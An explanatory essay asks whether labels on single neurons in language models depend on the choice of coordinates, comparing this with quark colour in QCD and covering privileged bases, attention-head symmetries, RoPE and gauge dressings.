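# Do labels on individual neurons depend on the choice of basis? A comparison with quark colour

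## Coordinates, symmetries and what a neuron label claims

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through many intermediate lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what those numbers stand for, often label a single entry in a list by what it responds to, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. But each list is a vector, and its entries depend on the axes used to write it down. In some parts of a network, one can rotate the axes and adjust the neighbouring weights (the numbers that training sets) so that the entries change but the outputs stay exactly the same. Quark colour is the best-known label in physics that a change of this kind makes meaningless. This raises the question of whether "this neuron detects French" states a fact about the network or only about the axes used to describe it.

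Some language models do contain neurons that can be labelled "French". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for single neurons whose activity indicates a property of the text. They averaged each neuron's activity over passages in different languages and picked the one that best separated French from the rest. Then they held that neuron at zero and measured the change in loss (the penalty for poor predictions of the next word). In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss rose by 8% on French passages and barely changed on others. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, it rose by only 0.2% on French passages. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that proving it responds only to French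 would be extremely difficult, partly because that requires first defining what counts as French.

That difficulty concerns the wording of the label. The prior question, about axes, is whether there was anything special at that position for a label to describe.

### One vector, two sets of axes

A basis is a set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers, called the vector's coordinates. Suppose a network's internal state has two coordinates, and for some French sentence the state is h = (5, 0), meaning five units along axis 1 and none along axis 2. The next layer has weights w = (2, 0). It computes the dot product of w and h by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 2×5 + 0×0 = 10. Anyone inspecting these numbers would conclude that coordinate 1 represents the feature and coordinate 2 is unused.

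Rotating both the state and the weights by about 53 degrees (cosine 0.6, sine 0.8) turns any pair (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The state becomes (3, 4), the weights become (1.2, 1.6), and their product is 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. Everything downstream receives the same number as before, but "coordinate 1 holds the feature" is no longer true, because both coordinates now carry part of it. It is still true that the state is five units long and points in the same direction as the weights.

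A rotation in d dimensions is a change of basis that preserves lengths and angles. The set of all rotations, including reflections, is called O(d). A permutation only reorders the axes. Swapping the two axes in the example gives h = (0, 5) and w = (0, 2), and their product is still 10. A signed permutation may also reverse some axes, but it still maps each axis onto an axis.

Cain (2026) explains in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that if a layer computes Wh, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged for any invertible matrix D. D can be a rotation, but it can also stretch some directions and squash others, which changes the angles between vectors. Cain tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The transformed network made the same prediction on every test image, but the cosine similarity between pairs of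 internal states (the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of how alike two inputs are to a network) shifted by 0.13 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours also changed.

An invariant is a quantity with the same value in every allowed choice of coordinates. Cain's experiment illustrates that whether a quantity is invariant depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed. Cosine similarity is invariant under rotations but not under invertible matrices in general.

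Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a symmetry in the strict sense as a transformation of the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input. Which symmetries a network has depends on what happens between one weight matrix and the next. Their survey works out the symmetries of the common building blocks, including the following for two weight matrices in a row.

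| Between the two matrices | Changes of coordinates that preserve the output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any invertible matrix |
| A rescaling that depends only on the vector's length | Rotations |
| The same function on each coordinate separately | Permutations |
| The function tanh on each coordinate | Permutations and sign flips |
| The function ReLU on each coordinate | Permutations and positive rescaling of each coordinate |

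The step that matters most for neuron labels is the drop from rotations to permutations, which the two-dimensional example shows. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we apply a ReLU to each coordinate of the state (0, 5), with weights (0, 2), the state doesn't change and the product is 10. If we rotate first, the state becomes (−4, 3), which the ReLU changes to (0, 3). The rotated weights are (−1.6, 1.2), so the product is 3.6. No other outgoing weights would restore the original output for every input, because the ReLUs now switch on and off along different lines. Swapping the two axes leaves the product unchanged, because the same function acts on both.

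### The parts of a transformer

Most of the cases concern the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In the notation of the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), each layer's attention block first adds its output to the stream. The layer's feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then computes its own output from the new sum and adds that too. The stream itself does no processing. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

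Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head uses weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the stream. These are short vectors, often with 64 or 128 coordinates each. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much weight the head gives to that other position's value. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

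The MLP processes each position separately. One matrix expands the stream vector into a longer list, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function acts on each entry of that list, and another matrix brings the result back to the stream's size. Some recent models, including the Llama 3 family, use a gated version that multiplies two such lists entry by entry, which still acts on one coordinate at a time. Here, "neuron" means an entry of the longer list, a coordinate that a nonlinear function acts on individually. The numbers in the residual stream or in a query are coordinates but not neurons.

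The remaining part is normalisation. Before a block takes its input from the stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, the gain. This version is called RMSNorm; the older layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates first. Dividing by overall size treats all axes alike, but each gain applies to a particular axis. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) accordingly counts layer normalisation, along with biases and elementwise MLPs, among the components that depend on a chosen coordinate system. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains are kept as a separate step, and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, signed permutations are the only rotations of the stream still allowed.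 Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix instead makes the other rotations possible again.

### Index and description

"Neuron label" can mean an index or a description, and a change of basis affects the two differently. The index is the neuron's position in the stored weights, and the description states what the neuron responds to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives both in its tables for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For example, one row lists neuron 808 of layer 26 with the description "French connectors or conjunctions".

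Other language models now write most descriptions of this sort. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), later work has built on a 2023 method in which Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and had it write an explanation.

Reordering the neurons changes their indices but not their descriptions. If we swap neurons 808 and 809, along with the weights into and out of each, the French neuron becomes number 809. It still responds to the same words and has the same effect on the output. The index identifies which neuron a description is about and doesn't affect whether the description is true.

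A rotation that mixes axes, however, can leave a label with no single coordinate to describe. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that fires on the word "return" only when it occurs in Go code. Suppose a part of a network that allows rotations has a French coordinate F and a Go coordinate G. The rotation from the example replaces them with 0.6F − 0.8G and 0.8F + 0.6G. The first goes up on French and down on Go, and the second goes up on both, so neither old label fits either coordinate. Updating the indices can't fix this, because French no longer corresponds to a single coordinate. With thousands of dimensions the dilution is far worse. A random rotation leaves roughly 1/√d of a feature's size on each coordinate, which is one part in 64 for d = 4,096. A researcher could still recover French by looking for its direction, but the label would no longer apply to a single coordinate.

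A good description of a neuron doesn't prove that its axis is special. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a successful description predicts when a feature will be active on new text, which is evidence of association but leaves its causal role open. They also cite work in which automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure. Arora and colleagues found a gap between association and control when they asked the model for the opposite of a word in nine languages. Neuron 808 separated the French prompts from the others without error, but they found no neuron that controls the output language by itself. A useful test of whether a network's original axes are special is to compare their description scores with those of rotated axes, because a high score on the original axes alone is weak evidence.

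### Privileged bases

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call a basis privileged if some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with its axes, for example because a function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate. In a transformer, they say, only the tokens, the attention patterns (the weights with which one position draws on others) and the MLP activations have a privileged basis. The residual stream, queries, keys and values do not, so they think it makes little sense to examine single coordinates of those vectors.

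A year later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserved the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. They held that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in such a basis.

A privileged basis is not necessarily interpretable, as the same paper states explicitly. An elementwise function encourages features to line up with the axes, but other pressures can outweigh this effect. A network may have more features to represent than it has neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons do not show that the axes are arbitrary, as *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) argues, because a unit can respond to several things and still favour some particular information more than a random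 mixture of all the units would.

The 2021 definition is based on the architecture, but other things could also make an axis special. Asking whether these axes are arbitrary combines three questions that can have different answers.

To find out whether the computation singles out the neuron axes, we can work out which changes of coordinates preserve the trained network's outputs. This is mostly algebra. If every rotation preserves them, we cannot distinguish one set of axes from another using the outputs alone.

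Training can leave a network in an unusual basis even when the network could compute the same function in any rotated one. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found this in a model they had built so that rotating the residual stream made no meaningful difference to its performance. A few coordinates still held far more extreme values than randomly chosen axes would produce. They tentatively suspected that the cause was the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training.

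**Do the axes recur in other models?** If separately trained networks arrive at similar axes, the axes reflect more than the accidents of one training run. De Varda and colleagues distinguish this from whether an axis matches something a human would recognise, such as grammatical number, because an axis could recur in every model and match no concept we have a word for. They call the axes of language models "partially canonical" because the axes agree across models better than random rotations of them do, but less well than the best rotation one can find. They also point out that if coordinates are fully arbitrary, studying single units reveals nothing that studying random directions would not. If coordinates are privileged, they add, the standard ways of comparing two networks miss part of what the networks have in common, because these methods ignore rotations by design.

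## The colour of a quark

Quarks are the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which holds quarks together. In QCD, every quark carries one of three kinds of colour charge, called red, green and blue, or a mixture of them. The names are only a loose analogy with light. Red, green and blue light together make white, and the particles that quarks form in nature are "white" in the sense that they have no net colour charge.

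### Rotating red into green

*Quantum Chromodynamics* (Huston, Rabbertz and Zanderighi, 2023), a review for the Particle Data Group's standard reference work, gives the quark field a colour index that runs from 1 to 3. If we ignore position and spin, a quark's colour is a vector of three complex numbers, ψ = (ψ_r, ψ_g, ψ_b). A red quark is (1, 0, 0) and a green one is (0, 1, 0).

A change of colour axes replaces ψ with Uψ, where U is a complex 3×3 matrix from the group SU(3). Every matrix in this group satisfies U†U = 1 and has determinant 1. Here U† is U with its rows and columns exchanged and every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. The first condition ensures that U preserves lengths and angles, as the rotations in O(d) do for real vectors. A complex 3×3 matrix has 18 independent real parameters. The first condition reduces these to nine and the second to eight, so there are eight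 independent ways to rotate colour.

Here are two such rotations.

| Old colour | Becomes under rotation A | Becomes under rotation B |
|---|---|---|
| red | green | (red + green + blue)/√3 |
| green | −red | (red − green)/√2 |
| blue | blue | (red + green − 2 blue)/√6 |

In each column the three results have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and both determinants are 1. Rotation A turns a red quark into a green one, and rotation B turns a red quark into an equal mixture of all three colours. Neither rotation changes the prediction for any experiment, so two physicists whose axes differ by rotation B can disagree about whether a quark is red even though they predict the same measurements.

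This works because nothing in QCD distinguishes one colour from another. In the equations that Huston and colleagues give, a quark's mass does not depend on its colour. If red quarks were heavier than green and blue ones, mass would single out the red axis, much as unequal gains single out the axes of a residual stream. QCD also has no counterpart to the ReLU, so colour space has no privileged basis.

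### A different rotation at every point

So far U has been the same matrix everywhere in space and time. Physicists call this kind of symmetry global. QCD has a much larger, local symmetry, in which the matrix U(x) can vary from one point x of space and time to another. We could apply rotation A here and rotation B a metre away, as long as U(x) changes smoothly in between.

This freedom causes a problem, because the theory has to compare the quark field at neighbouring points in order to describe how quarks move. The comparison is a derivative, and the derivative of the rotated field has two terms:

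∂(Uψ) = U∂ψ + (∂U)ψ

The first term is the old derivative rotated by U. The second exists only because U varies from place to place, and it would make the equations depend on the choice of axes.

The gluon field cancels it. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, and their field A assigns a 3×3 matrix to each point. In place of the plain derivative, QCD uses Dψ = (∂ + igA)ψ, where g sets the strength of the force. When the quark field rotates, the gluon field changes too:

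A → UAU† + (i/g)(∂U)U†

The second part of the new A contributes ig × (i/g)(∂U)U†Uψ, which equals −(∂U)ψ and cancels the unwanted term. This leaves U(Dψ), the old comparison in rotated axes. There are eight kinds of gluon because the gluon field has eight components, one for each independent rotation.

Computer simulations of QCD replace space and time with a grid. Each grid point has a quark vector, and each link between neighbouring points has an SU(3) matrix W. W translates the axes at point y into the axes at point x, so the comparison between the two quark vectors is ψ(x)†Wψ(y). If both vectors are red and W is the identity matrix, the result is 1. If a rotation A that turns red into green is then applied only at y, the vector at y becomes green and W becomes A†. Since A† turns green back into red, the result is still 1.

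We can therefore compare the colours of two quarks at different places only after we specify how to carry one colour vector to the other's location. The result can also depend on the route. A vector carried around a closed loop of links may come back rotated, and no choice of axes can remove that rotation, because it comes from a real gluon field in the region.

Transformers have small-scale versions of both kinds of freedom. Each attention head allows its own change of axes without changing the product of query and key, whereas the residual stream allows at most one rotation, shared by all layers.

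### Combinations that no rotation changes

No experiment has observed a quark or a gluon as a free particle. Detectors record hadrons, particles built from quarks, antiquarks and gluons. Huston and colleagues describe every hadron as a colour singlet, a combination that no SU(3) rotation changes. The two basic singlets are the meson, which has a quark and an antiquark, and the baryon, which has three quarks. Protons and neutrons are baryons.

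The colour state of a meson is

(r r̄ + g ḡ + b b̄)/√3

where the bar marks the anticolour of the antiquark. When colours rotate by U, anticolours rotate by the complex conjugate of U. We can check the result with the 53-degree rotation from the two-dimensional example, applied here to red and green only. Red becomes 0.6r + 0.8g, green becomes −0.8r + 0.6g, and the anticolours change in the same way because the numbers are real. The term r r̄ becomes

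0.36 r r̄ + 0.48 r ḡ + 0.48 g r̄ + 0.64 g ḡ

and the term g ḡ becomes

0.64 r r̄ − 0.48 r ḡ − 0.48 g r̄ + 0.36 g ḡ

Their sum is r r̄ + g ḡ, as before. For a general U, the coefficient of each product q_j q̄_k after the rotation is an entry of U†U. That matrix is the identity, so matching pairs keep the coefficient 1 and mixed pairs get 0.

Unlike the full sum, a single term of the meson state depends on the choice of colour axes. Rotation A turns r r̄ into g ḡ, so "a red quark with an antired antiquark" describes different states in different axes.

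The colour state of a baryon is ε_ijk q_i q_j q_k/√6. The symbol ε_ijk is +1 when i, j, k are the three colours in the order red, green, blue or a cyclic shift of it, −1 for the three reversed orders, and 0 if any colour repeats. Written out, the state is

(rgb + gbr + brg − rbg − bgr − grb)/√6

A rotation multiplies the whole expression by the determinant of U, which is 1. In geometry, the same formula gives the volume of a box from the three vectors along its edges, and a rotation doesn't change a box's volume.

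No particular quark in a proton is the red one, although popular accounts often say that a proton contains one red, one green and one blue quark. Their description does give the reader a fair idea of why the colours of three quarks cancel. Each quark has a one-third probability of being red, green or blue, and this stays true if we rotate the axes and call the new ones red, green and blue. The state does fix a relation between the quarks, because no two of them have the same colour whichever set of axes we choose.

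The minus signs also help explain how the Δ++, a short-lived particle containing three up quarks with their spins aligned, can exist. Quarks obey Fermi statistics, so a state must change sign when two identical quarks are swapped. Swapping two quarks in the Δ++ leaves everything except colour unchanged, so the particle could not exist without colour. The baryon singlet does change sign under this swap. Lavelle and McMullan recall in *The Colour of Quarks* that physicists first introduced colour for this reason.

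### Counting the colours

Nobody can measure whether a quark is red, but it is possible to measure how many colours there are. One way is to collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles. The two annihilate, and the energy can produce a pair of muons (heavier relatives of the electron) or a quark and an antiquark, which then turn into hadrons. The rate for each kind of pair is proportional to the square of its electric charge. A muon has a charge of 1 in size. An up quark has 2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each. Below about 3.7 GeV there is too little energy to make particles containing the next quark, charm, so the ratio of hadron production to muon production should be

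N_c × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = N_c × 2/3

where N_c is the number of colours. Without colour the ratio would be 2/3, and with three colours it is 2. Away from energies where short-lived particles make the rate spike, measurements come out slightly above 2. That is what QCD predicts once we allow for quarks that radiate gluons, which adds about a tenth at these energies.

The factor of 3 comes from the meson singlet. The collision creates the quark pair through a photon, which has no colour, so the pair must emerge in the combination r r̄ + g ḡ + b b̄. This is √3 times the normalised state, and squaring that factor gives 3. Changing the colour axes doesn't change the count, just as a room has three dimensions however we draw its axes.

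Experiments have also measured two constants of the group SU(3). C_F sets how strongly a quark emits gluons, and C_A sets how strongly a gluon emits further gluons, which it can do because gluons carry colour themselves. Eight matrices, t¹ to t⁸, generate the colour rotations, and the sum of their squares is C_F times the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of each squared matrix add up to 1/2, so those of the sum add up to 4. The sum has three equal diagonal entries, one for each colour, so C_F is 4/3.

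Because the sum is a multiple of the identity, C_F is the same for a red quark, a green quark and any mixture. C_A is defined in a similar way from the constants that describe how the eight matrices fail to commute, and for SU(3) it equals 3. *Angular correlations in three-jet events in ep collisions at HERA* (2008), from the ZEUS experiment, explains that these numbers enter a calculation when physicists average over all possible colours of the incoming particles and sum over all colours of the outgoing ones, which removes the individual labels and leaves constants of the group.

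The main measurements used the LEP collider at CERN, where electrons and positrons annihilated into jets, the narrow sprays of hadrons that quarks and gluons produce. In events with four jets, the pattern of angles between the jets differs depending on whether a quark emits two gluons, one after the other, or a gluon splits in two. Physicists fit a sum of such processes to the observed angles, with C_F and C_A as unknowns. *A Simultaneous Measurement of the QCD Colour Factors and the Strong Coupling* (2001), by the OPAL Collaboration, found C_F = 1.34 and C_A = 3.02 from one detector's data. The Particle Data Group review, *Quantum Chromodynamics* (2023), quotes world averages that combine several kinds of analysis. These averages appear below beside the values that two, three and four colours would give. The error listed is the systematic part, which is the larger one.

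| | C_F | C_A | C_A/C_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours, SU(2) | 0.75 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Three colours, SU(3) | 1.33 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Four colours, SU(4) | 1.88 | 4 | 2.13 |
| Measured | 1.30 ± 0.09 | 2.89 ± 0.21 | 2.22 |

The separate values clearly favour three colours, but the ratio alone would hardly distinguish three from four. The ratio is more useful for excluding other kinds of symmetry. According to the ZEUS paper, it would be 1 if the symmetry group were SO(3), the group of rotations of ordinary space, and 0 in a theory built from three copies of the symmetry of electromagnetism, where gluons would carry no charge.

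The shape of jets also reflects these constants. Huston and colleagues report that jets from gluons are broader than jets from light quarks and contain softer particles. In QCD, this difference is due to the gluon's larger colour charge.

The label "red" depends on the choice of axes, but the three-dimensional colour space and the constants of its symmetry group do not, so colour is not a fiction just because the label is arbitrary. Similarly, the number of dimensions that a neural network uses to represent French may be a good measurement even where rotations make the label on a single coordinate arbitrary.

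### The colour charge of a single quark

All of this concerns either whole hadrons or sums over colours. Physicists also talk about single quarks that carry colour, and models that treat a proton as three coloured quarks predict many of its properties well. It is harder to say whether there is any sense in which one quark has a definite colour, a question Lavelle, McMullan and several co-authors have worked on since the 1990s.

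In quantum theory an operator represents each measurable quantity. The total colour charge has eight components, and the operator for component a is

Q^a = ∫ d³x (J₀^a − f^abc A_i^b E_i^c)

Here J₀ is the density of colour charge in the quarks, A is the gluon field, and E is the strong force's counterpart to the electric field. The numbers f^abc describe how the eight rotations fail to commute, and repeated indices are summed. The second term is the charge that the gluons carry. In electromagnetism the f's are zero, so the second term vanishes and the total charge doesn't depend on the choice of axes. In QCD it does, because a local rotation of colour changes Q itself, as Lavelle and McMullan point out. The operator that is supposed to measure colour therefore has no fixed meaning, which is a deeper problem than the choice between the names red and green.

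Gauss's law rescues it in part. In electromagnetism, the law says that the electric flux out of a closed surface is proportional to the charge inside. QCD has its own version, which every physical state has to satisfy at every point:

J₀^a = (1/g) ∂_i E_i^a + f^abc A_i^b E_i^c

If we substitute this for J₀ in the formula for Q, the two terms with f cancel. What is left is

Q^a = (1/g) ∫ d³x ∂_i E_i^a

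and this integral over all of space equals the flux of E through an infinitely large sphere. For physical states, then, the total colour charge depends only on the field infinitely far away. A local rotation changes E to UEU†, so it can affect the charge only through the value of U at that distance. If U becomes the identity there, the charge stays the same. Bagan, Horan and colleagues, in *Effective Quarks and Their Interactions*, give the exact condition for SU(3): far away, U must approach one of the three matrices in the group that commute with all the others, and it must be the same one in every direction.

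That condition separates rotations that fade away at large distances, which only redescribe the same situation, from a constant rotation of the whole universe, which changes the flux at infinity for anything with a net colour. In *Charges in Gauge Theories*, Horan, Lavelle and McMullan conclude that a description of any charged particle must be unchanged by local transformations but must change under global ones, because an object that no global transformation affects has no charge. A hadron is a singlet, so neither kind of transformation changes it.

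### Colour relative to a reference

The quark field ψ fails the first half of this test because a local rotation changes it to U(x)ψ. By itself, it has no well-defined colour. The electron has a milder form of the same problem, and the physicist Paul Dirac proposed a solution. In electromagnetism, a local transformation multiplies the electron field by a phase that varies from point to point. Dirac multiplied the electron field by a factor, built from the surrounding electromagnetic field, that picks up the opposite phase, so the product doesn't change. He calculated the product's electric field and got the inverse-square field of a charge at rest. The product therefore describes an electron together with the field that always surrounds a real electron.

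Lavelle and McMullan extend this to quarks and call the extra factor a dressing. They build it by gauge fixing, a standard way to choose axes. Gluon fields that differ only by a local rotation form a family whose members all describe the same physical situation. A gauge-fixing condition picks one member. The Coulomb gauge, for instance, picks the one for which ∂_i A_i = 0. Given any gluon field A, let h be the rotation that relates it to the chosen member of its family. If we rotate the axes locally by U, the gluon field changes to a different member, h changes to compensate, and the dressed quark h⁻¹ψ stays the same. Its colour charge is therefore well defined.

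Ilderton, Lavelle and McMullan explain in *Colour, copies and confinement* that we can find the colour of a dressed quark in the Coulomb gauge. The dressing is the identity there, so the dressed quark has the same colour as the bare quark, say blue. In other axes the bare quark may be a mixture of colours, but the dressing compensates and the combination is still blue. Calling the quark blue therefore has a meaning again, but only relative to the Coulomb gauge and a set of axes fixed at infinity.

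In the same way, rotating a network's coordinates can scramble a label on them, but the label may become meaningful once we tie it to something that rotates with the coordinates. For example, we can describe a direction in an internal vector as "the direction that the next layer's French detector reads from", whatever its coordinates are.

A reference doesn't automatically give a useful label. Bagan and colleagues discuss another way to make charges invariant, by joining an electron and a positron with an infinitely thin string of electric field. The result is invariant, but its energy is infinite and grows in proportion to the distance between the charges, so it doesn't describe the real force between an electron and a positron. The Coulomb gauge is a better reference because its dressing describes a charge at rest, though dressings for moving charges need other conditions.

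Bagan and colleagues tested the Coulomb dressing on quarks by calculating the energy of a dressed quark and antiquark at different separations. The first approximation gave the expected 1/r potential. The next gave the larger of the two known contributions to the way the strong force weakens at short distances. That contribution is 4 units, and the one it left out is −1/3. So where such approximations hold, a quark with a relative colour behaves like a constituent of a meson.

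### Where the reference fails

The construction relies on the gauge-fixing condition picking exactly one member of each family of gluon fields, which it doesn't do in QCD. Vladimir Gribov found in 1977 that some families contain several members that satisfy the Coulomb condition. Isadore Singer proved soon afterwards that the same problem arises for every condition of this general kind, provided the fields behave suitably at infinity. Physicists call the extra members Gribov copies.

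Ilderton and colleagues worked out how a copy affects colour in SU(2), the version of the theory with two colours. They wrote down a gluon field that satisfies the Coulomb condition and a rotation U(x) that turns it into a different field that also satisfies it. The rotation is the identity at the centre and at infinity, so the total colour charge should be unaffected. Since both fields are already in the Coulomb gauge, the dressing is the identity for both and cannot compensate for U. The supposedly invariant dressed quark therefore rotates with the quark field. In one of their examples, the angle of the rotation at distance r from the centre is r/(1 + r³) radians when g = 1. The angle is largest at r ≈ 0.79, where it is about 0.53 radians. In some directions from the centre, a quark at that distance that had purely the first colour has about a quarter of its weight (sin² 0.53 ≈ 0.25) in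 the second after the rotation. The two descriptions give different colours for the same quark, and both have an equal claim to be its colour in the Coulomb gauge.

The failure doesn't show up in perturbation theory, which expands in powers of g around a vanishing gluon field. The fields in these examples contain terms in 1/g, so they become large when g is small and lie outside the expansion. This fits how physicists use colour. At very high energies the strong force is weak, so perturbation theory works and calculations with coloured quarks and gluons succeed, but at the scale of a whole proton the force is strong and the label fails.

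Lavelle, McMullan and their co-authors go further and suggest that this breakdown explains why nobody sees a free quark, because no consistent description of a single coloured particle exists outside perturbation theory. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest. The explicit copies in their SU(2) paper all lie outside the Gribov horizon, so a theory restricted to the fields inside it would exclude them. They reply that the restriction has no physical motivation and doesn't remove all copies. *Physical charges in QED and QCD* (Ilderton, Lavelle and McMullan, 2009) states that single colour charges can be defined after all if physicists find a way to eliminate the copies. The absence of free quarks would then need another explanation.

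## Coordinates inside an attention head

The attention head is the part of a transformer most like quark colour. It uses queries and keys only through their dot products, and many different pairs of vectors have the same dot product. The dot products therefore don't determine what the seventh number in a query, for example, detects.

Take q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), whose product is 3 + 2 = 5. Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds the second coordinate to the first. It turns the query into (3, 2). The inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ, subtracts the first coordinate from the second and turns the key into (3, −2). The new product is 9 − 4 = 5. This works for every invertible matrix, because

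(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

The weight matrices W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys. We can replace them with AW_Q and A⁻ᵀW_K, where A is an invertible matrix, and the model will still give the same output for every input, although all the numbers in its queries and keys may change. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) attributes this freedom to the lack of any function, such as a ReLU, that acts on the coordinates one at a time.

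In the example, the change of basis raises the first coordinate's contribution to the score from 3 to 9 and lowers the second's from 2 to −4, so their sum stays at 5. Similarly, a colour rotation changes the individual terms of a meson's colour singlet but not their sum. The match is exact because keys transform by the inverse transpose of the matrix applied to queries, and anticolours transform by the complex conjugate of the matrix applied to colours, which for an SU(3) matrix is the same as its inverse transpose.

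A head allows more freedom than colour in one way, because A can stretch and shear while colour rotations preserve lengths. The length of a query is therefore no more meaningful than its coordinates, and in the example it grows from 2.2 to 3.6. But a head allows less freedom across positions, because it uses the same weights at every token position and so needs the same A at all of them, while colour axes can vary from place to place. Bento and Seabra (2026) point out this difference in *Gauge Quant* when they borrow the word "gauge" from physics.

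### Two matrices that describe the whole head

The score a head gives to position j from position i is x_iᵀW_QᵀW_Kx_j, where x_i and x_j are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions. The weights enter only through the query-key matrix M = W_QᵀW_K, in which the factors A cancel. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that attention can therefore be written without queries or keys. Real models still compute them because it is much less work. In the smallest GPT-2, M would have 589,824 entries per head, compared with 98,304 in W_Q and W_K together.

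The basis for the values can be chosen separately. If we apply an invertible matrix N to the values, it passes through the head's weighted sum, and N⁻¹ in the output matrix W_O cancels it. This leaves the value-output matrix, W_OW_V, unchanged. That matrix determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a given token, while M determines which tokens it attends to.

Bento and Seabra use the freedom in the values to reduce the damage from rounding. Storing each of a model's weights in four bits requires heavy rounding, which works badly when a few coordinates are extreme, so they train rotations that spread the extremes out. They measured the perplexity of Llama 2 7B (its prediction error, where lower is better) on a single passage of 2,048 tokens. At full precision it was 4.08 with or without the rotations. With four-bit weights it was 13.22 without them and 5.45 with them,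 although part of that gain comes from a second set of rotations in the MLP, which the model has to carry out while it runs. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes affects a rounded model even though it makes no difference in exact arithmetic.

### The size of the freedom

One might still suspect that some cleverer change of weights preserves the output too. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that none does. For standard attention with h heads, the full group of symmetries is

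((GL(d_k))^h × (GL(d_v))^h) ⋊ S_h

GL(n) is the group of all invertible n×n matrices, and d_k and d_v are the numbers of coordinates in a key and a value. Each head has one freely chosen matrix for its queries and keys and another for its values. S_h is the group of reorderings of the heads, and ⋊ means that each head's matrices move with it when the heads are reordered.

The proof shows that equivalent models must have the same attention weights, up to the order of the heads, and that the query-key and value-output changes are independent of each other. It requires the weight matrices to have full column rank, so that no coordinate in a head is redundant. It also requires "head-wise attention controllability", which means roughly that inputs can steer one head's attention separately from the others'.

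Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, had reached the same group with a more concrete second condition, that no two heads have the same query-key matrix M. They need this condition because two heads with the same M attend to the same tokens, so only the sum of their value-output matrices affects the result. We could then move any part of one head's contribution to the other, and even a label on a whole head would be arbitrary. Tran and colleagues note that randomly initialised weights almost always satisfy such conditions.

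Wang and Wang count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. The usual design at that size has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 coordinates in each query, key and value. Each head then contributes 2 × 64² = 8,192 dimensions, so the 144 heads contribute 1,179,648, compared with eight for quark colour. They also tested changes of coordinates on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The permitted changes left the outputs the same to machine precision, while others they tried produced large errors.

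### What rotary position encoding fixes

GPT-2 encodes word order by adding a position vector to each token's vector at the start, which doesn't affect the freedom to choose coordinates inside its attention heads. Most recent language models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which reduces that freedom.

RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, so 64 coordinates make 32 planes. It rotates the vector in each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different frequency for each plane. In the original design, the fastest plane turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest of the 32 takes about 47,000. In the dot product of a query and a key, the two rotations partly cancel, leaving a rotation R that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The score is then qᵀRk.

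The matrix A from the example no longer works. Suppose the distance between the tokens makes R turn the plane by 90 degrees. The original key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and its dot product with the query (1, 2) is 5. The altered key (3, −2) becomes (2, 3), and its dot product with the altered query (3, 2) is 12. The two versions agree only when the tokens are at zero distance.

A change is safe only if A commutes with R at every distance. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves only a rotation and a scaling within each plane. Planes with different frequencies cannot mix or swap. In a head with 64 coordinates, the query-key freedom therefore drops from 4,096 dimensions to 64, while the values keep theirs because RoPE isn't applied to them. Some models use RoPE on only part of each query. Pythia, a family of public research models, uses it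 on a quarter of the coordinates, and the rest still allow any invertible matrix.

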